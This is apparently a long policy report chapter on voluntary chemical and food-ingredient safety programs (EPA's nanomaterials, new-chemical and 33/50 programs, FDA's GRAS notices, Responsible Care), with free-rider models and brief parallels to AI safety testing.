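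Deadlines and faster decisions would probably have brought in more Tier 1 submissions, but they would not have given EPA the power to compel a sponsor that declined the next tier. EPA largely accepted this. In its reply to the Inspector General, it called the Tier 2 commitments disappointing and concluded that "relying on a voluntary process is not a viable strategy." By then, the agency had revised the program in response to public comments, but no chemical had gone through the new version.

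### Who reported nanomaterials, and who agreed to test them

EPA had more basic questions when it began the Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program. It did not know which nanomaterials companies were selling, how much of each they produced or how they handled them.

The in-depth program sought new studies of only a few representative materials. EPA estimated that each in-depth response would take 2,500 hours, compared with about 154 hours to send existing information to the basic program. It planned for 15 in-depth responses and 240 basic ones.

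EPA then contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations to find volunteers, and its staff promoted the program at over 30 meetings. According to EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009), 16 companies and associations had responded by the six-month target date in July 2008. Twenty-nine had responded by December 8, reporting 123 materials, and another seven companies had promised to send information.

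EPA had asked for a separate response on each material, so the 123 materials reported were about half of what it had planned for. One participant, Strem Chemicals, accounts for roughly half of the materials on EPA's list, including many gold, platinum and cobalt particles that differ in size or coating. Most participants reported only one or two materials.

The submissions were most useful on what the materials were, what companies used them for and how they protected workers. Very few included studies of toxicity or what happens to the material in the environment. Many participants also claimed some of their information was confidential, which limited what EPA could publish.

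Only four companies joined the in-depth program: SouthWest NanoTechnologies, Swan Chemicals, Unidym and Selah Technologies. All four had offered carbon nanotubes or other carbon nanoparticles. BASF, Dow, DuPont and General Electric had taken part in the basic program but had not signed up for testing. Even the four volunteers had not yet agreed to any particular test, because EPA planned to start designing the studies with them in 2009.

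### How EPA estimated what was missing

EPA had no list of eligible materials, so it could not simply count the ones that no company had reported. Instead, it compared the submissions with two outside inventories.

One came from Nanowerk, a company that catalogs nanomaterials for sale. The Wilson Center's Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies compiled the other, a list of consumer products whose makers appeared to claim the products contained nanomaterials. EPA worked through them roughly as follows.

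1. It identified the materials. This was straightforward for most of Nanowerk's 2,084 entries, but the Wilson Center listed products, not ingredients. EPA could work out at least part of the chemical identity of the nanomaterial in 467 of the 606 products.
2. It grouped materials by chemical. Particles of the same form of titanium dioxide count as one chemical, even if they come in sizes of 10 and 20 nanometers and so count as two materials.
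3. It set aside chemicals that were new under TSCA, such as carbon nanotubes, and others outside the program's scope.
4. It kept the chemicals that seemed to be in real commercial use. For Nanowerk, EPA required at least five commercial forms of the chemical, because materials with fewer were often made to order or available only for research. For the Wilson Center's list, one consumer product was enough.
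5. It combined the results with the submissions it had received by September 1, 2008, and counted the overlap.

EPA identified about 91 commercially relevant chemicals. Companies had reported nanomaterials made from 28 of them, but for 13 of the 28 they had reported only research and development, which suggests that the companies selling those 13 commercially had not come forward. Companies had reported commercial production of the other 15.

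The coverage rate therefore depends on what one counts.

| What EPA counted | Reported to the program | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Commercially relevant chemicals, with any submission | 28 of 91 | 31% |
| The same chemicals, reported as in commercial production | 15 of 91 | 16% |
| All existing chemicals found at the nanoscale, including for research | 34 of 234 | 15% |
| Individual nanomaterials likely to be on the market | EPA gives only a percentage | about 10% |

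In *Nano Confessions*, Denison preferred the last two measures. He calculated that under 10 percent of individual materials had been reported, 123 out of more than 1,800 (corrected from 1,600). The lower figures are not necessarily fairer, because many small variants of one chemical can inflate the count of materials, and a company with a gram of a material in a laboratory is a less urgent target than one selling it by the ton.

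All of these rates are rough, for reasons EPA acknowledged. Nanowerk did not separate research materials from commercial ones or regularly check that they were still available, and it left out some types, including nanoclays. The Wilson Center relied on manufacturers' claims, so its inventory probably missed companies that used nanomaterials without advertising them and may have included companies that used the word "nano" only as marketing. The inventories also included products outside TSCA, such as cosmetics, and products from abroad that might never have reached the United States.

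Some of these errors understate the program's coverage and others overstate it. EPA chose the threshold of five commercial forms for the interim report, and a different number would have changed the result. Leaving out carbon nanotubes also removed a material that several participants had reported.

The market was also changing quickly. EPA used the February 2008 version of the Wilson Center's list, which had 606 products. By 2009 the list had more than 1,000, according to GAO.

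The comparison was still useful because it gave EPA some idea of how many chemicals companies had left out, which EPA could not have learned from the reports alone. Its main weakness is that it did not identify the companies that had stayed out of the program. EPA could not even tell whether each participant had reported everything it made.

### Why EPA called the nanomaterials program successful

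EPA concluded that the program "can be considered successful." In less than a year, the agency had received a good deal of information that it would not otherwise have had. The submissions covered 12 of the 14 nanomaterials that OECD governments had chosen for an international testing program. They also helped EPA identify several companies that should have notified it before making new chemicals.

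The same report acknowledged that companies had not reported nearly two-thirds of the relevant chemicals (63 of 91 is 69 percent). EPA also conceded that many of the gaps in health and safety data it had hoped to fill remained. Its verdict makes sense for a survey of the industry, since the agency did learn what many companies were making, but it is much too generous for a program whose stated aims included encouraging companies to produce new test data.

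In 2005, according to Denison, a group with members from different sides of the issue urged EPA to develop mandatory reporting rules alongside the voluntary program and to end the basic part after six months at most. EPA set a six-month target, but it kept accepting submissions afterwards and did not develop the rules.

EPA also offered little reward for participating. Some commenters had suggested exempting participants from future reporting requirements, or letting them file overdue notices on new chemicals without a penalty. EPA refused to exempt anyone from TSCA, but it offered to list participants on its website. A company unsure whether it had filed the right notices could draw EPA's attention to the problem by volunteering.

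### The British scheme

Defra's scheme, which started in September 2006, asked only for existing data, but it had received just nine submissions by May 2008, seven from industry and two from academia (Bergeson, 2008, *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme*). None had arrived in the latest quarter.

Defra then helped pay for a telephone survey of companies and researchers. It promised to keep the data it collected confidential, and offered advice by phone or in person to anyone who wanted to submit data. These steps brought little improvement. CSEP Library's *Voluntary Reporting Schemes and Nanotechnology* (2009) cites a total of 11 submissions from the scheme's seventh quarterly report. Two came from academia, so industry had sent nine in about two years.

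Defra's figures do not show how many British organizations had data to submit, so a participation rate is hard to calculate. EPA had nearly three times as many participants within a year, but it drew on a larger economy and ran a bigger campaign. EPA wrote that it had learned from other countries' schemes that voluntary reporting needed confidentiality, outreach and deadlines. Defra's survey combined confidentiality and outreach, but it came only in the last few months of the scheme.

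### From existing data to new tests

In both American programs, participation fell when EPA moved from asking for existing information to asking for new tests. Sponsors in the children's program submitted Tier 1 assessments for 15 of the 23 chemicals. Tier 1 could require some new testing, but EPA had deliberately chosen chemicals whose basic data already existed or would soon be available. When it asked for higher-tier studies of seven chemicals, it received none. Three of the seven were flame retardants on their way off the market, but EPA received no studies for the other four either.

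EPA never expected every participant in the nanomaterials program to run tests, but the program still fell short of the agency's own planning figures. It reached about 51 percent of the planned number of basic responses and 27 percent of the in-depth ones. The drop would probably be steeper if both figures counted information EPA had in hand, because the in-depth figure counts companies that had only agreed to take part.

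These numbers are small, and the two requests differed in more than the need for new tests. Companies that joined the children's program in 2001 may have had different managers and budgets by the time EPA told them what else it wanted. The in-depth nanomaterials program had been open for less than a year when EPA counted its four volunteers. But the drop is consistent with the HPV Challenge, whose sponsors proposed new tests for fewer than a tenth of the data points. Requests for existing data can also fail, as the British scheme shows.

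EPA drew much the same conclusion about nanomaterials, writing that the response to the in-depth program "suggests that most companies are not inclined to voluntarily test ..." It said it would consider using its TSCA powers to require reporting and testing. Canada was already preparing a mandatory survey.

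## What did companies submit before sale when testing was optional?

Few companies tested a new industrial chemical before sending EPA the required 90-day notice. EPA estimated in 2005 that only about 15 percent of these notices included any health or safety test data.

Two American systems are closer in timing to AI evaluations than the voluntary programs were, because they let companies decide how much safety evidence to produce before selling a product. One was EPA's review of new chemicals. The other is the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) treatment of food ingredients that are "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS), which a company can start selling without telling the government.

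### What a new-chemical notice contained

In the notice, a company identified the chemical and described how it would make it, how much it expected to produce, what the chemical was for, and how workers or the environment might come into contact with it. Besides its own test data, it had to describe any other data it knew about or could reasonably find. If EPA took no action within the review period, the company could go ahead. (Congress changed this in 2016, and EPA now has to reach a decision on each new chemical.)

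Most notices contained no test data, according to GAO. It explained that companies had no incentive to run the tests, because some took over a year and some cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Companies may also have avoided testing because they had to send EPA any results they already had, including bad ones.

Michael Walls of the American Chemistry Council disputed the idea that companies filed notices with no information. In *GAO Sounds Off on Chemical Regulation*, he said a company would be "remiss" to leave out safety data on a chemical people could be exposed to. Some of the chemicals without health data may have involved little exposure. But Walls was describing good practice, which he agreed the law did not require.

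Outsiders could check very little of what companies submitted. About 95 percent of notices contained information that the company claimed was confidential, and TSCA generally kept EPA from sharing such information, even with state regulators.

### How EPA reviewed chemicals without test data

EPA relied mainly on models that compared a new chemical with tested chemicals of similar molecular structure. Read-across in the HPV Challenge used the same idea, except that companies made the estimates instead of EPA.

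1. EPA analyzed the chemical's structure and searched the scientific literature and its own files for related chemicals.
2. It used its models to predict toxicity, and the company's figures to estimate releases and exposure.
3. It dropped chemicals that looked low in toxicity or unlikely to reach people or the environment in harmful amounts. Only about 20 percent of notices went on to a full review.
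4. For the rest, it could take no action, impose controls until the company produced test data, or ban the chemical until the company had done studies and EPA had evaluated them.

EPA's models predicted some properties better than others. In 1993, EPA and the European Union compared EPA's predictions with test data that companies had submitted in Europe. EPA was good at identifying chemicals that break down slowly in the environment, but less good at identifying ones that break down quickly. In 2001, the manufacturer PPG Industries checked predictions for a group of polymers. The predictions were highly accurate for toxicity to rainbow trout, but wrong in about a quarter of cases for effects on algae growth.

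Predictions of general health effects were weaker, because they depended on whether anyone had tested a suitably similar chemical. EPA officials acknowledged that nobody had validated the models' overall accuracy for regulatory purposes. They defended the models as a way to find the chemicals that most needed attention, and believed the models were more likely to wrongly flag a chemical as hazardous than to miss a hazard.

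The exposure estimates could become outdated because a company did not have to update its notice if it later produced far more of a chemical than it had told EPA, or sold it for other uses. EPA could require a new notice for significant new uses of a chemical, but it first had to write a rule for that chemical, and it did so for only a small percentage of these chemicals.

Even with these limits, the reviews led to a good deal of action. By 2005, EPA had taken steps to limit exposure to about 3,500 of the 32,000 new chemicals that companies had submitted, or 11 percent. (GAO also gives a broader total of more than 40,000 submissions, which would bring the share down to about 9 percent.)

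### EPA's defense of optional testing

Charles Auer, the head of EPA's toxics office, thought that compulsory testing before manufacture could do harm. He estimated that the information EPA wanted would cost about $250,000 per chemical. A company would have to spend this before it knew whether anyone would buy the chemical, and Auer argued that the expense could hinder the development of better ones. A testing requirement could leave people worse off if it kept a new chemical from replacing a more dangerous one.

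GAO's figures give his argument some support. EPA had reviewed more than 40,000 submissions, but companies had gone on to manufacture only about 20,000 of the chemicals. At Auer's price, fully testing all 40,000 would have cost around $10 billion, roughly half of it for chemicals that never went into production.

Karen Florini, a lawyer at Environmental Defense, called it "scandalous" that companies could bring new chemicals to market without any actual data. She pointed out that reliable models did not exist for many kinds of harm, especially long-term health effects other than cancer. As a compromise, GAO favored letting EPA require test data once a company's production reached a certain volume. Companies would not have to test chemicals that never found buyers, which answers most of Auer's objection, but the results would arrive after people had begun to use the chemical.

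### Food ingredients that companies declare safe

Since 1958, companies have needed FDA approval before using a new food additive. The law exempts ingredients that are generally recognized as safe (GRAS) for their intended use. PBS News' *What additives are in your food?* (2026) notes that for nearly 70 years companies have been able to decide for themselves whether an ingredient qualifies, without informing FDA.

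An ingredient exempted as GRAS must have the same quantity and quality of safety evidence as an additive, according to *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*, FDA's economic analysis for a rule it proposed in 2026. The necessary data must also be public, and qualified experts must generally agree that the use is safe. But when a company does not tell FDA about an ingredient, nobody at the agency checks whether it met any of these conditions.

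Since the late 1990s, FDA has invited companies to send it their conclusions that substances are generally recognized as safe (GRAS). Under the older procedure, FDA had to write a regulation in response to each petition, which took so long that it discouraged companies from applying. When FDA made the newer procedure permanent, it wrote in *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe (Final Rule)* (2016) that the procedure gave companies "a strong incentive" to take part.

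By March 2025, 673 companies and other notifiers had filed 1,309 notices. FDA publishes them in a searchable inventory, so outsiders can see much more of the evidence than they could in EPA's new-chemical notices.

### How many ingredients FDA never heard about

Nobody knows how many ingredients companies have declared safe without notifying FDA. A 2011 study estimated that there were about 1,000 in human food, based on interviews with the food industry and a review of public notices. FDA treats that as a minimum. It assumes a range of 1,000 to 3,000 for human and animal food together and uses the midpoint, 2,000, as its main estimate.

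Neither figure includes another 1,740 flavors. FDA knows about most of these, but no FDA regulation authorizes them. Companies sell them on the judgment of an expert panel run by the Flavor and Extract Manufacturers Association. The share of ingredients that companies reported to FDA depends heavily on which of these numbers one accepts.

| Ingredients without a notice | Share with a notice |
|---|---|
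| 1,000 (FDA's low estimate) | 57% |
| 2,000 (FDA's main estimate) | 40% |
| 3,000 (FDA's high estimate) | 30% |
| 2,000, plus the 1,740 flavors | 26% |

These percentages are rough. FDA counts each notice as a different ingredient, although a company can file a second notice for a new use of the same ingredient. The total also includes notices that companies later withdrew.

FDA's estimate for new ingredients is more favorable. It thinks companies declare 82 a year to be GRAS and submit 64 of them, or 78 percent, for review. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Secret GRAS determinations may outnumber FDA reviews* (2023) argues that as many as 130 new ingredients a year may bypass FDA, which would reduce the share submitted to about a third. FDA's numbers are also hard to reconcile with each other, because at 18 unreported ingredients a year, reaching its main estimate of 2,000 would take more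 than a century.

### Companies as judges of their own ingredients

A company that decides whether its own ingredient is safe has an obvious interest in the answer. The requirement that experts generally agree is supposed to limit this, but the industry can choose the experts. The flavor panel is a clear example, since the manufacturers' own trade association selects and convenes it. (The independence of outside evaluators is also a problem for AI testing.)

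The notices that companies did file give some idea of how well their conclusions hold up. FDA had finished with 1,215 of them by March 2025:

- In 961 cases (79 percent), it wrote that it had no questions about the company's conclusion.
- In 231 cases (19 percent), it stopped its evaluation because the company asked it to.
- In 23 cases (2 percent), it found that the notice did not provide a sufficient basis for calling the ingredient GRAS.

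So about one in five notices did not end with a favorable letter. Companies withdrew notices ten times as often as FDA formally rejected them. Not every withdrawal should count as a failure, since some companies may have wanted to add data and try again, but withdrawing was also an easy way to avoid a formal rejection. According to Gibson Dunn's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances* (2026), a withdrawal has no regulatory consequences under the current rules.

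Companies had also been willing to show FDA these conclusions. In its economic analysis, the agency assumes that unreported ingredients are similar to reported ones. That is probably too optimistic, because a company with weak evidence has more reason not to report. FDA acknowledges that it may learn of an unsafe ingredient only after people have had problems with it, and that it has declared some uses not GRAS after such cases.

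### The attempt to make notices mandatory

Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. ordered FDA on March 10, 2025 to explore ways to stop companies from declaring on their own that ingredients are safe, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration's First Unified Agenda Lists FDA Proposal to Overhaul GRAS Regulations*. FDA published a proposed rule, *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2026), on August 11, 2026. FDA is taking public comments until December 9 and has not issued a final rule.

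Under the proposal, a company would have to tell FDA why it considers an ingredient GRAS, unless one of seven exceptions applies. If FDA stopped evaluating a notice, the company would not have met the requirement, so companies could no longer withdraw notices without consequences. For ingredients already on sale, companies would have one year to send a shorter submission without the underlying safety data. FDA would publish a list of these. Beveridge & Diamond's *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations?* points out that a listing would not mean FDA had reviewed the company's conclusion or agreed with it.

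The rule would take effect 60 days after FDA published the final version, and companies would then have 18 months to comply. FDA estimates the cost to itself and the industry at about $10.5 million a year over ten years. This estimate excludes the cost of any new safety studies, which FDA could not estimate.

Officials repeated at a webinar in October that GRAS ingredients would remain exempt from premarket approval under the proposal (Sherman, 2026, *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in push for mandatory notifications, requests comments*). Gibson Dunn notes that a company could even start selling an ingredient before it sent the notice. If it sent none, FDA would consider that when choosing which ingredients to review after sale.

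Consumer Reports' *A Regulatory Mirage* (2026) objects that the proposal does not require a safety evaluation before sale. The Center for Science in the Public Interest (2026), a consumer group, called the proposal an important step forward but said it lacked clear means of enforcement and left FDA without complete information on the chemicals already in food.

FDA may not have the power to go much further than its 2026 proposal. In 2016, it said Congress had not expressly authorized it to require GRAS notices. Kyle Diamantas, the acting FDA commissioner, presented the 2026 proposal as respecting the limits of the agency's authority. Even so, it could face a legal challenge.

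Congress could settle the question. JD Supra's *A New Recipe for GRAS?* compares four pending bills. When FDA announced its proposal in August, no GRAS bill in Congress had sponsors from both parties.

New York came closer to a law of its own when its legislature passed a bill that would have made companies report their unnotified GRAS conclusions, and the scientific basis for them, to the state. The state would have published both. The bill would also have banned three additives. The state Senate approved it 60 to 0, according to the New York State Senate's *NY State Senate Bill 2025-S1239F*, and the Assembly approved it 106 to 32, according to the Post-Journal's *Hochul vetoes food additive, ingredient disclosure bill* (2026).

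Industry groups warned that the bill could raise production costs. Anna Kelles, its sponsor in the Assembly, disputed this, saying that most members of the American Bakers Association already avoided potassium bromate, one of the three additives. She also defended the disclosure requirement, arguing that companies making these judgments should already have the evidence. FingerLakes1.com's *Hochul vetoes food additives bill, and Kelles vows to bring it back* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed the bill on November 20, 2026, and that Kelles promised to reintroduce it.

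### When the agency can hold up a product

Companies mostly submitted evidence they already had, both before and after a product went on sale. Few paid for a new toxicity study just for a notice to EPA. Many food companies sent FDA their reasoning for why an ingredient was safe, but by FDA's main estimate, more than half of GRAS ingredients reached the market without a notice.

A reward can make companies more willing to submit notices. Makers of packaging and other materials that touch food rarely file GRAS notices because they prefer a separate FDA notification program that offers them market exclusivity.

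The power to hold up a product also affects how often a regulator acts. GAO told the Senate that between 1976 and 2006, EPA restricted only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals under TSCA. By then, EPA had acted to reduce the risks of more than 3,600 new ones. Some of that gap has other causes. EPA had to meet a higher legal standard to ban an existing chemical, and a product without customers is easier to restrict.

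Test rules are a closer comparison. To limit a new chemical until test data arrived, EPA had to make much the same findings as for a test rule. The maker of a chemical already on sale could keep selling it during the years EPA spent writing the rule. But EPA could propose an order blocking or limiting production of a new chemical, so the company lost money from the delay.

Yet about 85 percent of notices came without health data. EPA let four out of five notices through after an initial screening, so a company could reasonably expect approval without tests. If EPA did impose controls, a company that could accept them might still decide that the tests weren't worth the cost. EPA could delay a sale to demand data, but it seldom demanded any, so companies had little reason to produce data in advance.

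The default when an agency does nothing also matters. Before 2016, a company could start making a new chemical once EPA's review period ran out. One of the bills in Congress, from Representative Frank Pallone, would reverse that default for food by barring companies from using a new GRAS ingredient until FDA had stated in writing that it did not object.

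## Why do some companies leave testing to others?

The maker of a new chemical had to send EPA its own notice, but in the HPV Challenge a company could wait for another producer of the same chemical to sponsor it. If the program kept EPA or Congress from imposing stricter rules, even producers that had paid nothing would benefit. Yet companies sponsored 88 percent of the chemicals, so any explanation has to cover why some companies paid as well as why others held back.

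### A simple model of joining

Whether a firm joins a voluntary program depends on four quantities:

- c is what joining costs the firm.
- m is what a mandate would cost each firm in the industry.
- p is the chance of a mandate, which may fall as more firms join.
- r is the firm's private gain from joining, such as a better reputation, more customers or goodwill from regulators.

A firm that considers only its own interests joins if

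(fall in p from its own entry × m) + r > c

Suppose an industry has ten firms, with c = 1, m = 3 and r = 0. The chance that legislators impose a mandate is 0.8 if fewer than seven firms take part and 0.2 if seven or more do. A mandate costs every firm 3, whether or not the firm had volunteered.

| Firms that join | Expected cost to each joiner | Expected cost to each firm that stays out |
|---|---|---|
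| 0 | – | 2.4 |
| 6 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| 7 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 1.6 | – |

If six firms have joined, a seventh would lower the chance of a mandate from 0.8 to 0.2. Since a mandate would cost it 3, joining cuts its expected cost by 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. Joining costs only 1, so it joins. An eighth firm would pay 1 and gain nothing. None of the seven would leave, because the chance of a mandate would return to 0.8. Seven firms joining and three free-riding is therefore stable, although the free-riders do better than the firms that join.

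It is also stable for no firm to join, because the first to join would pay 1 without changing the odds of a mandate. The ten firms would then expect to lose 24 in total, compared with 13 if seven of them joined. No firm can change this alone, but a trade association might if it can get seven firms to commit at once.

The example depends heavily on the chance of a mandate dropping suddenly when the seventh firm joins. If each of the ten firms instead lowered that chance by 0.06, for the same total of 0.6, each would gain only 0.18 by joining, and none would join. The threat of a mandate also has to be credible. If its chance started at only 0.2, a seventh firm that removed it completely would gain just 0.6, too little to make it join. A private gain above 1 would bring in all ten firms whatever legislators did.

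### What economists have found with similar models

The closest published model is in Dawson and Segerson's *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (2003). In the model, a regulator limits an industry's total emissions and threatens to tax every firm's emissions if the industry exceeds the limit.

In the simplest example, two identical firms emit 10 units each and the regulator wants a total of 16. If both participate, each cuts to 8 units and earns $96. If only one does, it has to cut to 6 units and earns $84, while the other keeps emitting 10 and earns $100. If neither participates, the tax leaves each with $64. Each firm would rather the other made the cuts, but a firm that expects its rival to stay out will participate, because $84 is better than $64. So one firm participates, the other free-rides and the industry meets the target.

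With a tougher target of 12 units, a lone participant would have to cut to 2. It would earn $36, the same as under the tax, so it is also possible that nobody joins.

Dawson and Segerson show that the first result also holds in larger industries. Some firms join, others free-ride, and the industry still meets its target and earns more than it would under the tax. But the cleanup costs more than necessary, because participants make expensive cuts while free-riders skip cheap ones.

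In their model, the tax is certain if the industry falls short. Real threats are vaguer, and firms can influence them. In *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, Glachant (2003) lets both the threatened limit and its chance of becoming law be determined within the model. In the ten-firm example, lobbying against a mandate may be a cheaper way to lower p than joining a program.

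### The companies behind the orphan chemicals

In February 2004, Environmental Defense wrote to the chief executives of 202 companies that had reported making or importing HPV chemicals that had no sponsor. It asked whether they still produced the chemicals and, if so, why they were not sponsoring them. *Orphan Chemicals in the HPV Challenge* (Denison, 2004) reports that 110 companies replied. A company could give several reasons for the same chemical.

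| Reason for not sponsoring | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Does not make or import the chemical, or will soon stop | 26% |
| Is one of several producers, or a minor one | 20% |
| Considers the chemical or its use safe, or sees no need for tests | 17% |
| Would work with others or accept a test rule | 15% |
| Considers the chemical exempt from the program | 13% |
| Considers it covered by another sponsored chemical or category | 12% |

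The second reason, which is close to an admission of free-riding, appeared in only a fifth of the replies. Many of the other companies had a better excuse. Denison accepted 29 percent of the replies as sufficient and rejected 53 percent. He also concluded that half of the 532 chemicals then without sponsors had probably fallen below the volume threshold. Between 156 and 259 were true orphans.

Some companies asked for a test rule, even though the model assumes that firms want to avoid a mandate. Suppose five companies make equal amounts of a chemical that has no data. A company that sponsored the chemical alone would pay the full $250,000 that EPA estimates for a base set. Under a test rule, it could make the others contribute and pay only $50,000. For 11 chemicals, companies told Environmental Defense that a test rule was appropriate or necessary to share the burden. For another 29, they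 said they had tried to form a consortium, were trying to, or would be willing to.

A test rule could still hurt a manufacturer in court. Chemical Processing's *Voluntary action might head off additional regulatory measures* warned companies in 2005 that EPA would have to make preliminary findings about a chemical before ordering tests, and that people suing the manufacturer could use those findings against it. The article advised readers to make every effort to avoid a rule.

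When the first companies signed up, EPA was planning to require testing of any chemical that had no sponsor by December 1, 1999, according to Environmental Defense Fund's *Companies Volunteer Early to Fill Key Data Gaps on Over 1,100 Chemicals*. By July 2007 it had rules in force for only 6 percent of the unsponsored chemicals, so producers that ignored the threat had judged it correctly.

Denison also named the companies that reported making the most orphans, led by Koppers Industries with 13 and United States Steel with 10. Both made chemicals from coal or coke ovens, a sector in which many companies had ignored the Challenge and his letters. A steelmaker that sells coal tar as a by-product probably has less to gain from the chemical industry's reputation than a company that sells mostly chemicals.

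BASF and Dow came next with eight each, so even large, well-known companies did not always participate fully. Many of the companies on Denison's list had sponsored other chemicals, so they seem to have decided chemical by chemical, which the ten-firm example leaves out.

The survey is limited because nearly half of the companies did not answer, and those that did knew Environmental Defense would publish their replies. Environmental Defense also could not write to some producers because they had claimed their link to a chemical as confidential.

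### Who joined the industry's own program

The chemical industry had already tried to protect its reputation collectively. In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990, 14 percent of Americans had a favorable opinion of the industry, down from 30 percent in 1980. In industry polls, most people did not distinguish between chemical companies.

The American Chemistry Council, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created Responsible Care in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The program's codes listed more than 100 management practices but did not specify how much pollution a company had to cut. Companies assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members described its approach to slow members as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist."

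King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They found that firms were more likely to be members if they were larger, concentrated on chemicals, or had names or brands that business students recognized. All three results fit the model, since these firms had the most to gain from a better reputation for the industry.

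Members also tended to pollute more than other firms of their size and sector. They may have joined to get help or a respectable label. In this case, r was high for the companies whose membership should have reassured the public least.

King and Lenox found no sign that membership made firms clean up faster. Members improved more slowly than nonmembers, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for fixed differences between firms.

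A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), dealt more directly with the problem that members differed from non-members before they joined. It followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. One of its methods used the characteristics of a company's other plants to predict whether the company would join. An earlier version gave the example of Dow, which might join because of political pressure over a plant in New Jersey. That pressure would not directly change pollution at Dow's Louisiana plant, so the Louisiana plant can help show the effect of membership itself.

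Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the program. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase would cancel roughly four years of progress.

*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), by the same researchers, found a much better result for safety. It estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69 percent reduction. A second method, which matched members with similar nonmembers, put the figure at only 0.66. Both methods suggest a benefit, but its size is uncertain.

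One possible reason for the contrast is that an accident can destroy a company's own plant, while neighbors bear most of the harm from routine pollution. A company that learns how to prevent accidents has good reason to do so even if nobody checks.

The association made independent certification mandatory in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. All the results above come from before that change.

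King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry's safety institute, which had fewer members and was backed by a government regulator. The institute twice shared its assessment of a plant with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. King similarly concludes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, that effective programs rely on pressure from outside groups or the threat of regulation and need impartial checks.

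### EPA's 33/50 program

In 1991, EPA asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals, including benzene, lead and mercury. It aimed to reduce national releases by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995, measured from 1988. Companies could choose their own targets, and EPA did not penalize them for staying out or leaving.

Thirteen percent of the 10,167 eligible companies joined, but they accounted for more than 60 percent of the releases, according to EPA (1999). EPA tried hardest to recruit the biggest polluters, and 64 percent of them signed up, compared with fewer than 14 percent of the smaller companies. The country reached the 50 percent goal in 1994, a year early.

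This looks like the outcome in Dawson and Segerson's model, in which some firms join, others stay out and the industry still meets its target. Participants cut their releases by 64 percent between 1988 and 1995, while nonparticipants cut theirs by 40 percent. Some participants contributed little, though. Of the 779 whose pledges EPA could measure, 186 missed their targets.

It is much harder to say how much of the reduction the program caused. GAO found in 1994 that 40 percent of the reductions reported by then came before the program existed, and 26 percent came from companies outside it. An international treaty was also phasing out two of the 17 chemicals.

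Researchers have reached different conclusions. In *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, Vidovic and Khanna (2011) studied 2,034 facilities whose parent companies had joined a voluntary pollution-reduction program. Of these facilities, 126 had also made their own commitments. Releases at those 126 fell by 46.3 percent from 1991 to 1995, compared with 42.8 percent at the others. After adjusting for other differences, they found no reduction they could attribute to a facility's participation.

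*Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (Bi and Khanna, 2012) also used data on individual facilities, but found that participants cut their releases significantly faster than nonparticipants. The two studies may disagree partly because they used different comparison groups. In the first study, the facilities that had made no commitment still belonged to companies that had promised reductions, so they were harder to outperform.

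Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, studied 319 manufacturing firms and found that the program reduced pollution. They also concluded that regulators scrutinized participants less afterwards, and that firms joined partly because they expected this. EPA had officially said that participation would not affect enforcement. Innes and Sam found no evidence that companies joined to attract environmentally minded customers.

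The reward for joining the 33/50 program may have come largely from regulators, in the form of fewer inspections. It probably worked because companies valued fewer inspections, but it would be risky in a testing program, because a regulator that relaxes its scrutiny of volunteers is less likely to notice when their data are poor.

### Making free-riders pay

The law can remove much of the advantage of waiting for others to test. If companies cannot agree on how to split the cost of testing required by a TSCA test rule, EPA can set each one's share, starting from the presumption that each company pays in proportion to its production. Delaying entry to the market may not avoid the cost either, because a company that enters within five years of the data's submission can also owe a share.

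The European Union applies the same principle more widely. Its 2007 chemicals law generally requires companies registering the same substance to submit their hazard data jointly. They have to share existing animal studies and divide the costs fairly. A company that refuses to share such a study cannot complete its own registration. Small companies complained that larger ones were overcharging them, and in 2016 the EU introduced rules requiring companies to itemize the costs.

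Companies can also share costs in a voluntary program, as the HPV consortia did. Sharing lowers c for each member, but a consortium cannot charge a producer that refuses to join. The American and European rules work because a company that refuses to pay is legally required to produce the data itself, or loses its right to sell the chemical.

### Eight companies and one target

The PFOA Stewardship Program shows that voluntary action can work under the right conditions. PFOA is a persistent chemical used in making nonstick coatings and other products. In January 2006, EPA asked eight major companies to cut their emissions of PFOA and related chemicals, and the amounts in their products, by 95 percent by 2010, and to work toward eliminating both by 2015. All eight joined and eventually told EPA that they had met the goals.

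Only eight companies were on the list, so a refusal would have stood out. In the model, this means each company's decision could noticeably change the chance that EPA would act against it. The 33/50 program had more than 10,000 eligible companies, and most could decline without anyone noticing.

The companies also had strong private reasons to stop using PFOA. Researchers had found it in the blood of people across the country, and lawsuits over contaminated drinking water had begun. A month before the program started, DuPont agreed to a $16.5 million settlement with EPA, which had accused it of failing to report information about the chemical's risks. 3M had announced in 2000 that it would stop making PFOA. For these companies, r included avoiding future lawsuits.

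The target also helped, because each company reported its progress every year against a fixed baseline and EPA could see who was falling behind. The HPV Challenge had no equally simple measure, since a sponsor and EPA could disagree about whether a chemical's data were complete.

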